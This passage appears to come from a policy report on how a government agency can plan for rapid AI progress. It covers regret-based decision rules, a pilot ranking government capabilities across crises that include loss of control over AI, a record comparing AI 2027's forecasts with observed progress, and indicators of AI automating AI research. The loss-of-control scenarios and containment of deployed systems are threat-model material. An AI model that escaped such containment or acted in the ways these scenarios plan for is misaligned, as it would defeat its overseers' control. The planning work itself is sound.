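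The two views conflict over the fourth group of measures, which includes encouraging competition and the release of open models. These measures would spread defensive tools but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changes course can affect only later models. The fast scenario therefore matters more for decisions about open models than for decisions about screening DNA orders.

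### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* is a method for choosing a plan that works acceptably in many futures, without first agreeing on their probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a proposed plan and test it in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail, change it, and test it again.

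RAND used the method with a water agency in southern California, which had adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 cases. Nearly all the failures combined three conditions: much less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and larger than expected effects of climate change on imported water. When RAND kept the same early investments but had the agency check its supplies every five years and respond to any large gap, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with some additional early investment, which failed in 25 cases. These results come from a model, so they don't show how the plan has performed in practice.

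The method can also show which assumption a disagreement depends on. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two official analyses concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found this to be one of the two most important. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

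One common way to compare plans is by *regret*, the difference between a plan's cost in a scenario and the cost of the best plan for that scenario. Suppose our agency has four options, with these total costs, including losses, in millions of pounds:

| Plan | Fast progress | Medium | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Two-year programme | 1,200 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
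| Programme and emergency team | 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Crash programme | 900 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The crash programme is best if progress is fast, but it costs £400 million more than waiting if progress is slow. Adding an emergency team to the ordinary programme is never the cheapest option, but its largest regret is only £100 million. An agency that wanted to limit its regret would add the emergency team, and could make that choice without estimating any probabilities.

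The choice still depends on which scenarios the agency includes. If every loss in the fast scenario were ten times larger and the cost of each plan stayed the same, the regret from choosing the team would be almost £4 billion and the crash programme would be chosen instead. Adding an extreme scenario can therefore change the decision as much as giving that scenario a high probability would. Robust decision making still requires the agency to decide which scenarios are plausible, though it shows more clearly how much depends on that judgement.

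### The capability-based planning pilot

The water agency had a reasonable model of rainfall and water supplies, but nobody has an equally good model of how a government's choices would affect an AI crisis. In a pilot study completed in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues instead used people's judgements to assess which government capabilities would help in a wide range of crises.

They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each class they selected three yes-or-no questions, which gives eight possible combinations of answers. For biological threats, the questions were whether someone intends the harm, whether that person is authorised to use the AI, and whether only a few people have access to it. They looked for a scenario for every combination and chose the most severe if several fitted.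 This produced a library of 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers).

In the study, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system's access to computing power. Team members judged whether each capability would be relevant to a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. They listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice.

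The team compared several decision rules:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Is at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Is at least partly effective, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Is at least partly effective, and has no substitute |
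| Worst-case | Meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Getting institutions to act and working with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Getting institutions to act satisfied that rule in only 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems that companies had already deployed satisfied it in 32%, the highest share. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this similar across rules in a full study, governments could start work before they agree on how much risk to accept.

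The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because some rules are stricter versions of others. Any capability that meets the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also meets the no-regret rule there. The rules also use the same ratings, so if the team overrated international cooperation, cooperation would rank too high under several rules.

The pilot's figures imply that containing AI matters outside existential crises too. The team identified four capabilities, all involving containment, that only the existential scenarios seemed to require. If that were right, a government could treat them as insurance against the very worst cases. But containing deployed systems was decisive in nine of the 28 scenarios (32%), and the team classed only seven as existential. It must therefore have been decisive in at least two others, perhaps among the cyber scenarios, whose severity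 the team had not yet rated.

The results on preparation time are more relevant to the agency. In loss-of-control scenarios, a government could not improvise the relevant capability in 62% of cases, compared with 36% for cyber attacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a government with eleven might be little better off than one with none. These numbers are also provisional. The same small team wrote the scenarios and assigned the ratings, and it covered only a fifth of the capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues don't claim that their scenarios or ratings are representative.

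Even a complete study would not give the agency everything it needs. The team preferred crises with a clear trigger, so it probably missed slower harms. The method ranks capabilities, but the agency still needs estimates of cost and lead time to decide how much to spend on each and when to start.

### Which measures need the fast scenario

The agency can separate its measures by adding one term to the decision rule. Let B be the benefit that a measure brings however fast AI improves. The agency should take the measure if

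B + p · e · L > C

If B is greater than C, the measure is worth taking even if the fast scenario is impossible. If B is smaller, the measure's expected benefit from the fast scenario has to make up the difference. With the original numbers and a B of 0.8, the smallest p that justifies the measure falls from 1% to 0.2%.

Several measures are probably justified even without considering the fast scenario. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, monitoring of trends and forums for international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are much more concerned than Narayanan and Kapoor about AI that automates AI research, but they look for measures that are cheap, or clearly beneficial, even if that risk turns out to be unlikely. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they recommend requiring companies to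 report serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Agreement between people with such different expectations is a better reason to adopt these measures than either argument alone. Mengesha and colleagues suggest an even cheaper measure, deciding in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis.

Other measures are worthwhile only if progress is fast. They include an emergency team on permanent standby, powers to halt a training run, and limits on which models companies can release. The agency can often do the easier parts of these early. It can draft a bill to halt dangerous training runs without asking Parliament to pass it, or agree with other departments on which staff they would lend without moving anyone yet. Fist and colleagues take a similar approach to slowing down AI research. They want the government to define now which levels of automation would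 be dangerous, and to push companies away from the riskiest research only if AI reaches those levels. They aren't certain that this push would do more good than harm.

Holding back the second part is especially important for measures that are hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They warn that rules tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. But a bill that is ready to introduce still takes months to pass, and the agency has to include them in its lead time.

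The secure facility doesn't fit either group. It takes two years to build, so it won't be ready by August 2027. If AI first becomes able to do month-long real projects in 2029 or later, the facility will be ready in time. The case for building it, which is the agency's most expensive preparation, therefore depends more on the agency's central forecast than on its worst case.

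## Recording how far actual progress departs from the scenario

The agency has to keep comparing actual progress with its scenario to see whether its secure facility is still likely to be ready in time. It has to log what it finds, with dates, in a *divergence record*. Someone who joins the agency in 2028 should be able to tell from this record what the agency knew at each review and which figures it relied on.

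### What to write down

For each entry, the agency copies one claim and its date from the scenario, chooses the indicator in advance, and fills in the rest at each review. The agency's own scenario doesn't begin until January 2027, so the examples here come from *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025.

Revenue is the simplest measure to check, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared OpenAI's with that of the scenario's leading company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to judge how much AI is speeding up AI progress. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which gives a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. For long tasks, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of the company's own research tasks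 that AI agents complete.

| | Revenue | Speed-up due to AI | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario's claim | The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast | AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% success |
| Date in the scenario | Late 2025 | About April 2027 | End of 2026 |
| Indicator | OpenAI's revenue in the latest month, times 12 | The part of Anthropic's acceleration that AI caused | Agents' success on OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours |
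| Observed value | About $20 billion | About 1.7 (METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3–3) | 35% in October 2026 (interval to be added) |
| Source | Lifland and Kokotajlo | METR's assessment, via Lifland and colleagues | OpenAI |
| Version | Figure for late 2025 | October 2026 data, including unreleased models | OpenAI's internal estimate, November 2026 |
| Verdict | Slightly ahead | Five months ahead, at one company | Not yet due, probably behind |
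| Judged by | Two of the scenario's authors | Some of the scenario's authors | The agency |
| Next review | January 2027, against $55 billion for 2026 | February 2027 | January 2027 |

The indicator in the last column doesn't quite match the claim. The claim is about the kind of coding task that METR uses, while OpenAI's figure is about real research tasks, which are usually messier. A 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day suggests that 80% on three-week tasks is a long way off, but the agency should note the mismatch next to its verdict.

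The agency also needs a short, fixed list of verdicts, such as "ahead", "on pace", "behind", "not yet due" and "impossible to judge". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a different fast scenario from 2024, marks claims as "open" or "pending" if their deadline hasn't passed. It also doesn't count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was behind the path sketched in the scenario.

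The record also needs a rule for scoring partial successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

### Three measures of divergence

The agency can express the gap between scenario and reality in three ways:

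ratio of levels = actual level / scenario's level on the same date

lag = date when reality reached a level − date when the scenario reached it

pace ratio = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took

A negative lag means that actual progress is ahead of the scenario. Both times in the pace ratio start from the scenario's starting date, and a ratio above 100% means that actual progress is faster than the scenario.

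Suppose the scenario reaches a certain time horizon after 12 months and AI systems actually reach it after 16. The lag is 4 months and the pace ratio is 12/16, or 75%. The ratio of levels also depends on how fast the scenario grows. If its horizon doubles every 4 months, it is 8 times the starting value in month 12 and 16 times in month 16, so in month 16 reality is at half the scenario's level. If reality then continues at the same 75%, the measures develop like this:

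| Month | Scenario's level | Actual level | Ratio of levels | Lag | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 4 months | 75% |
| 32 | 256 | 64 | 25% | 8 months | 75% |

The ratio of levels has halved even though the pace of actual progress hasn't changed. An official who looked only at that column might think AI progress was stalling.

Dividing the actual test score by the predicted score tends to make the gap look too small. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, which is 88% of the predicted score but only 19% of the predicted gain.

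The lag is the easiest measure to explain to a minister, and the agency can compare it directly with its lead times. But people tend to assume that the lag stays constant. In month 16, an official who added the four-month lag would expect an event that the scenario places in month 36 to happen in month 40. If progress stayed at 75% of the scenario's pace, the event would happen in month 48.

The pace ratio is unstable early in a scenario. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which gives a pace ratio of about 33%. A four-month delay at the end of a two-year scenario would give 86%.

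Later on, the pace ratio reacts too slowly to changes in speed. Suppose AI takes 16 months to cover the scenario's first 12 months, then covers the next 12 in 8. After 24 months the pace ratio is 100%, even though AI has progressed at 150% of the scenario's pace since month 16. The agency should therefore also calculate the pace since its last review.

Measurement error affects all three measures. Suppose the measured level in month 16 is 8 times the starting value, but the true level could be half or twice that. The scenario reaches the true level somewhere between month 8 and month 16, so the pace ratio could be anything from 50% to 100%. Errors of this size are realistic for time horizons. For example, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is more than twice the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original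 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grading in February 2026. They calculated a pace ratio for each of 15 numerical predictions about 2025. Seven of these concerned the growth of companies' computing power. To limit the weight of those seven, they averaged the ratios within each category and then combined the categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on the method, which they summarised as roughly 65%. The individual ratios have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

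Grouping predictions by category can change the average score. Suppose the seven computing predictions all score 100%, and the other eight, in four categories of two, all score 50%. The mean score is then 73% across predictions but 60% across the five categories.

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while OpenAI's valuation and the coding benchmark were well behind. Computing power grew mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. The graders' best guess was that no company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure.

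For METR's 80% time horizon, the measured pace of progress relative to the scenario depended on the baseline. It was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 66% of the pace in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. An agency that finds a mistake in its own scenario will also have two possible baselines, and should report progress against both.

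The lowest score, 17%, was for *uplift*, the speed-up that AI gives to the company's research on algorithms. One of the scenario's authors explained in a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the score rests on an educated guess. It was low mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in April 2025, when the scenario began. They wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project (2026) accepts that this score is arguably too harsh.

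The agency should record both the level of uplift and its increase, since the level shows how far AI still has to go and the increase shows how fast it is progressing. Suppose the scenario has uplift rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, but actual uplift rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The increase matches the scenario's, but the pace ratio is zero because uplift has only just reached the scenario's starting value.

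The authors have revised the overall result several times:

| Date | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | 15 predictions for 2025 |
| July 2026 | About 75% | A preliminary update with newer data |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | A changed set of predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | Only the speed-up due to AI |

For the August result, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also split uplift into two estimates, one for public AI systems and one for those companies use internally. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't cleanly measure an acceleration. Dropping the coding benchmark, which had one of the worst results, would probably have raised the average on its own.

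The projected dates depend heavily on the exact percentage. *AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028, and at 90%, in May 2027. Using 75%, Lifland and colleagues expected an automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone, in mid-2027.

The authors graded themselves, which is the obvious weakness of this grading. They chose the indicators, estimated the values that nobody can observe, and decided how to average them. They also use the result in their forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder one month earlier because of the 75% figure. There is no sign that they looked for a flattering result. In February they preferred the method that gave the lowest scores, and they published the underlying values. But an official with a budget to defend might be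 less scrupulous. The agency should fix the indicators and weights before the results come in, and ask someone outside the team to do the grading.

Whether 65% is a bad result also depends on what the scenario was for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the AI 2027 scenario as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning progress would be slower in four cases out of five. Progress should fall short of a government's worst case even more often than that. If actual progress regularly runs at 100% of the agency's worst case, the scenario isn't severe enough.

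### Outside gradings and the November update

In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was about a month behind. Counting from the scenario's publication, the predictions took about six months instead of five, a pace ratio of 83%. At that pace, the scenario's final stage, set in December 2027, would come about six months late.

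Other forecasters' errors also varied by indicator. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the result was 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about a factor of two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most, including his own, underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months, a pace ratio of 33–100%.

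By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, had judged that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. Naam, an outside observer, had by then compared the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and concluded that AI's performance on real research tasks was behind the scenario and falling further behind.

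Both verdicts could be right, because Naam looks at what AI can do, mostly at OpenAI and Google, while METR's evidence is about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. AI can be less capable than the scenario predicted and still be improving faster, at least for a while. If Anthropic's models keep improving at this speed, the gap in capability should start to close.

The five-month lead also depends on how a speed-up in overall progress is converted into a progress multiplier. With the formula in *AI 2027*, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires a multiplier of 2.4. The scenario's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so this conversion gives a lead of only about two months. The agency should write down any conversion it uses, because a reviewer who used a different one could report a different lead from the same evidence.

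Rewriting the whole plan because of one such entry would be a mistake. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that AI could advance very fast in 2027, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He argues that a plan that only works if the crucial events happen in 2027 is also a bad plan.

### How the UK revised its scenarios

Sometimes the planners change the scenario itself. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published them in April 2025. It replaced them in June 2026 because AI had become much more capable, investment and use had grown, and the geopolitical situation had changed. After comments from peer reviewers, it changed the uncertainties on which it scores each scenario:

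| 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Capability, which now includes constraints such as computing power and data |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access |
| Safety | Security |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption, with labour displacement as a separate uncertainty |
| Geopolitics | Global cooperation |

It also rewrote all the evidence behind them. Separating adoption from job losses was sensible, because a company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Suppose a department scored "level and distribution of use" 3 in 2025, because many companies used AI but few workers had lost their jobs. In the new edition, the same facts might score 4 for adoption and 2 for labour displacement. A department that compared the old 3 with the new 4 would report a rise that hadn't happened.

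Departments should also keep old editions of the scenario, because each new edition starts from current facts and so resets the gap between scenario and reality to nearly zero. Suppose AI progresses 1.5 times as fast as the scenario assumes, and each January a department writes a new scenario that starts from the current level but keeps the old growth rate. Every December, it will find that reality is six months ahead of that year's scenario. After three years, reality is 18 months ahead of the original scenario, but the latest comparison shows only six. If the department has discarded the original, it may not notice that it has underestimated the pace of progress three times.

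*AI 2027* is a good example of this kind of record. The AI Futures Project kept the original date and text, and separately dated a later clarification about its forecasts. When Lifland and Kokotajlo had newer data in July, they added a dated note to the February grading and left the 65% figure unchanged. Readers can therefore see what they believed at each point.

The starting date needs the same care. The first UK scenarios described 2030 as it looked from 2023, so they cover seven years. A department that counted from their publication in April 2025 would get less than six years, and its pace ratios would be wrong.

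### Corrected and replaced measurements

A measurement can change even when AI has not. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time horizon estimates, which lowered those for recent models by up to 20%. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake concerned regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values, and fixing it affected earlier models less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

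If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% downward correction equals about 1.3 months of progress. An agency that entered an old figure in February and a corrected one in April would wrongly think that AI progress had slowed. It should add the corrected value with its date and calculate the trend from corrected values only. It should also keep the old entry, so that people can understand the decisions based on it. METR's tracker makes this fairly easy because it lists results from the original and enlarged task sets separately, with the raw data and code.

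A test that has become too easy is harder to deal with. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the best models could do almost all the tasks in even the enlarged set. The usual solution is to run several models on both the old test and the new one, and use the results to convert the scenario's figures. But one conversion factor may not fit every model. Switching to the enlarged set, for instance, lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 but raised the one for GPT-5. The agency should therefore use models close to the current level for the conversion, and start a new entry if those models give different conversion factors.

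### Vague claims, favourable indicators and averages

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, but some were hard to get wrong. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI assistants able to use a computer would "struggle to get widespread usage" in mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was correct, but *AI 2027* hadn't defined "widespread". A claim such as "fewer than 10% of office workers use one every week" would have been easier to judge.

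The scenario's more specific claims were more clearly wrong. In the scenario, the leading company was 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, while the graders estimated the real lead at 0–2 months. In August, Lifland and colleagues also marked the scenario's section on mid-2026 as more of a miss, because there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power.

Putting a number on a claim doesn't always help. The largest error in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* came from measuring public attention to AI with one particular survey, which showed no increase. The authors still think that people pay much more attention to AI than a year earlier, and wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure. There may be no suitable measure yet for claims about whether an AI system shares its developers' goals. One reader of the paper commented that nobody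 can grade such a claim until something goes wrong. The agency can keep these claims in its record, but should mark them as impossible to judge and leave them out of any average.

The choice of indicator can determine whether AI progress appears ahead of or behind the scenario. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. The longest and shortest of these horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is nearly two years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Someone could use this gap to support either conclusion by choosing the easily checked tasks or the internal ones. The agency should settle on its list of indicators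 before it sees the results, and report all of them at every review.

The arithmetic mean of pace ratios can mislead. Suppose one indicator has a pace ratio of 50% and another has 200%. Their mean is 125%, so reality seems to be ahead of the scenario. But it is equally valid to divide the real times by the scenario's times, which gives 2 and 0.5. These also average 1.25, which now means that reality takes 25% longer than the scenario and is behind. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 100% either way.

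Averaging can also hide a single fast-moving indicator, which is the more serious problem for planning. Suppose the indicators for office work, scientific research and robotics have pace ratios of 50%, 60% and 70%, while the one for AI's ability to break into computer networks is at 160%. The average is 85%, so the agency might decide that it has time to spare when its cyber defences would already be late. It should report each indicator separately and put the one with the highest pace ratio at the top of the page.

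## Which developments to monitor

The agency can monitor only a small fraction of the available numbers about AI. A good indicator bears on an assumption that differs between scenarios. It also changes early, someone independent can measure it, and companies can't easily game it.

Anthropic's scenarios for AI development illustrate the first requirement. According to The Decoder, the company has sketched three: progress could stall, AI could keep making researchers more productive while people set the direction, or AI systems could build their successors without people. The number of people who use chatbots could rise in all three, so counting users wouldn't help distinguish the scenarios. A better indicator is the share of AI research that no person directs, which would become large only in the third.

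An indicator is *leading* if it changes before the event the agency is preparing for, and *lagging* if it changes afterwards. Suppose the emergency team takes three months to assemble. An indicator that changes one month before AI can do month-long projects is leading, but the team will still be two months late. A lagging indicator can still confirm what an earlier one suggested.

Developers can inflate test scores, sometimes by accident. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, and that researchers have found test questions in training data. They recommend keeping some tests secret from developers and adding new questions to others every month.

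Few indicators meet all four requirements. Data on research inside AI companies gives the earliest warning, but outsiders can rarely check it. Employment statistics are independent but arrive late. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to compare several imperfect signals, such as time horizons, results on privately held tests, and AI researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI advances quickly.

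### Computing power and investment

If companies add computing power faster than the scenario assumes, they can train larger models and run more experiments, so the scenario's dates may be too late. Companies hold the exact figures, but listed companies publish their investment, and a large data centre is hard to hide during construction. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow the economics of hardware and investors are risking their own money.

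However, an agency that watched only computing power would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) notes that rival companies have been able to rule out extremely rapid progress elsewhere because they can roughly estimate each other's stock of chips. If better software alone can produce such progress, neither companies nor governments can rule it out this way.

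### General capability

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are the obvious measures to monitor. Independent organisations calculate both. A faster rise than the scenario allows would suggest that the scenario's milestones will also come early. Such measures need constant work to stay useful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch began tracking nine more benchmarks in June and another 13 by early July, seven of which feed into the index.

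Both measures mostly cover models that companies have released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside the companies.

Sarma and colleagues suggest one trigger based on general capability. If AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress. The trigger doesn't specify a success rate or a kind of project, and the kind of project matters a lot. Applying Redwood Research's ratios for different kinds of software work to the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, on tasks that are easy to check, but only four to six hours on typical internal tasks at AI companies. Officials could therefore disagree about whether AI crossed the trigger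 months ago or is nowhere near it.

### The share of AI research that AI does

The most important group of indicators tracks how much AI is speeding up its own development, because fast scenarios depend on that speedup. Sarma and colleagues call AI's effect on the speed of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which rates its research and development tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Over 90% was at AL3 or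 above, and none was at AL5.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calls the index a prototype, built it from Slack messages and other internal work records, and plans to publish it regularly. There are only two data points so far for the share that Claude leads, too few to project when it will reach 50%. A straight line from 1% through 26% would reach 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points would reach it in October 2026.

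Sarma and colleagues' other example of a trigger is that AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. Whether Anthropic has reached this trigger depends on which automation levels count as substantial. According to its figures, the company is far past the trigger if AL3 counts, was about halfway there in August if only AL4 and above count, and hasn't started if only AL5 counts. The agency should write "more than 50% at AL4 or above" and specify whether one company reaching that level is enough.

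In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This describes what the system can do, not how much of OpenAI's research it does, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. The claim also doesn't include a success rate, but OpenAI's estimate of 35% for tasks of four to eight hours suggests that the system often fails.

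As a remedy, Epoch AI has proposed a common list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on the O*NET database of American occupations. Companies could then report separately on tasks such as writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run next. Reports on the second task would probably be more informative for the agency, because a scenario with very rapid progress requires AI with good scientific judgement.

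### Why heavy automation may bring little acceleration

A company can automate most of its research tasks without moving much faster, because the remaining work and the wait for experiments both limit its pace. If AI does 90% of the tasks instantly but the other 10% used to take half of the researchers' time, research can go at most twice as fast.

The same point applies to Anthropic's 26%. Suppose every task used to take equally long, AI saves 80% of the time on the tasks it leads, and it saves 10% on the rest. The total time falls to

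0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.72

of what it was, so research goes 1.4 times as fast. With the *AI 2027* formula, overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.2. The savings here are invented, but the example shows why the agency can't read a speed-up directly from the index.

Bottlenecks also move. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the people who review it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. More code is also not the same as more progress. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic suggests people now write a lot of code that they would once have thought not worth the effort. If coding used to take half of their time, and the other half of the job has to grow in step with it, even instant coding could only double the output.

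Researchers' own estimates of their productivity are unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR estimated a twofold acceleration for the whole company. Infobae reports that METR treated the staff figures as very weak evidence because they came from quick, informal polls and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

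In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, since they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise hard to study. The agency could use them to see which tasks AI helps with most, and ignore the multipliers.

### When faster progress sustains itself

Even a real speed-up may not keep growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would continue to accelerate if a company stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and show that full automation doesn't guarantee it, because a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each new idea is much harder to find than the last.

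Their model uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithms improve partly because of the algorithms that researchers already have, and partly because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

a + b · c > 1

where a is the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

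Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so growth gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. This might not last long, because b will fall again if researchers have to wait for experiments.

In a rough calculation with real data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made research about 9% more productive. The difference compounds. If the index rises 15 points in a year, research becomes 3.6 times as productive at 9% per point and 8.1 times as productive at 15%.

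The 9% figure is based on AI engineers' own estimates of their gains, so if they overestimated, the true figure is lower. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising lately, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their result is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast. Anthropic keeps adding computing power, so AI can speed up the company's progress even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The agency should therefore follow both the current speed-up and the gain per index point. If the gain passed 15%, the agency would need to replace the single 2027 speed-up in its scenario with doubling times that keep getting shorter.

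Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. The agency might then see a dramatic acceleration at the AI companies and still have to wait for AI that can do month-long projects in other fields.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

In a rough research note in March 2025, the research organisation Forethought proposed treating AI as very dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. *Software progress* means getting the same capability from less computing power, through better algorithms, data and ways of using a model. If the computing power needed for a given capability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four, so after a year the company would need an eighth as much.

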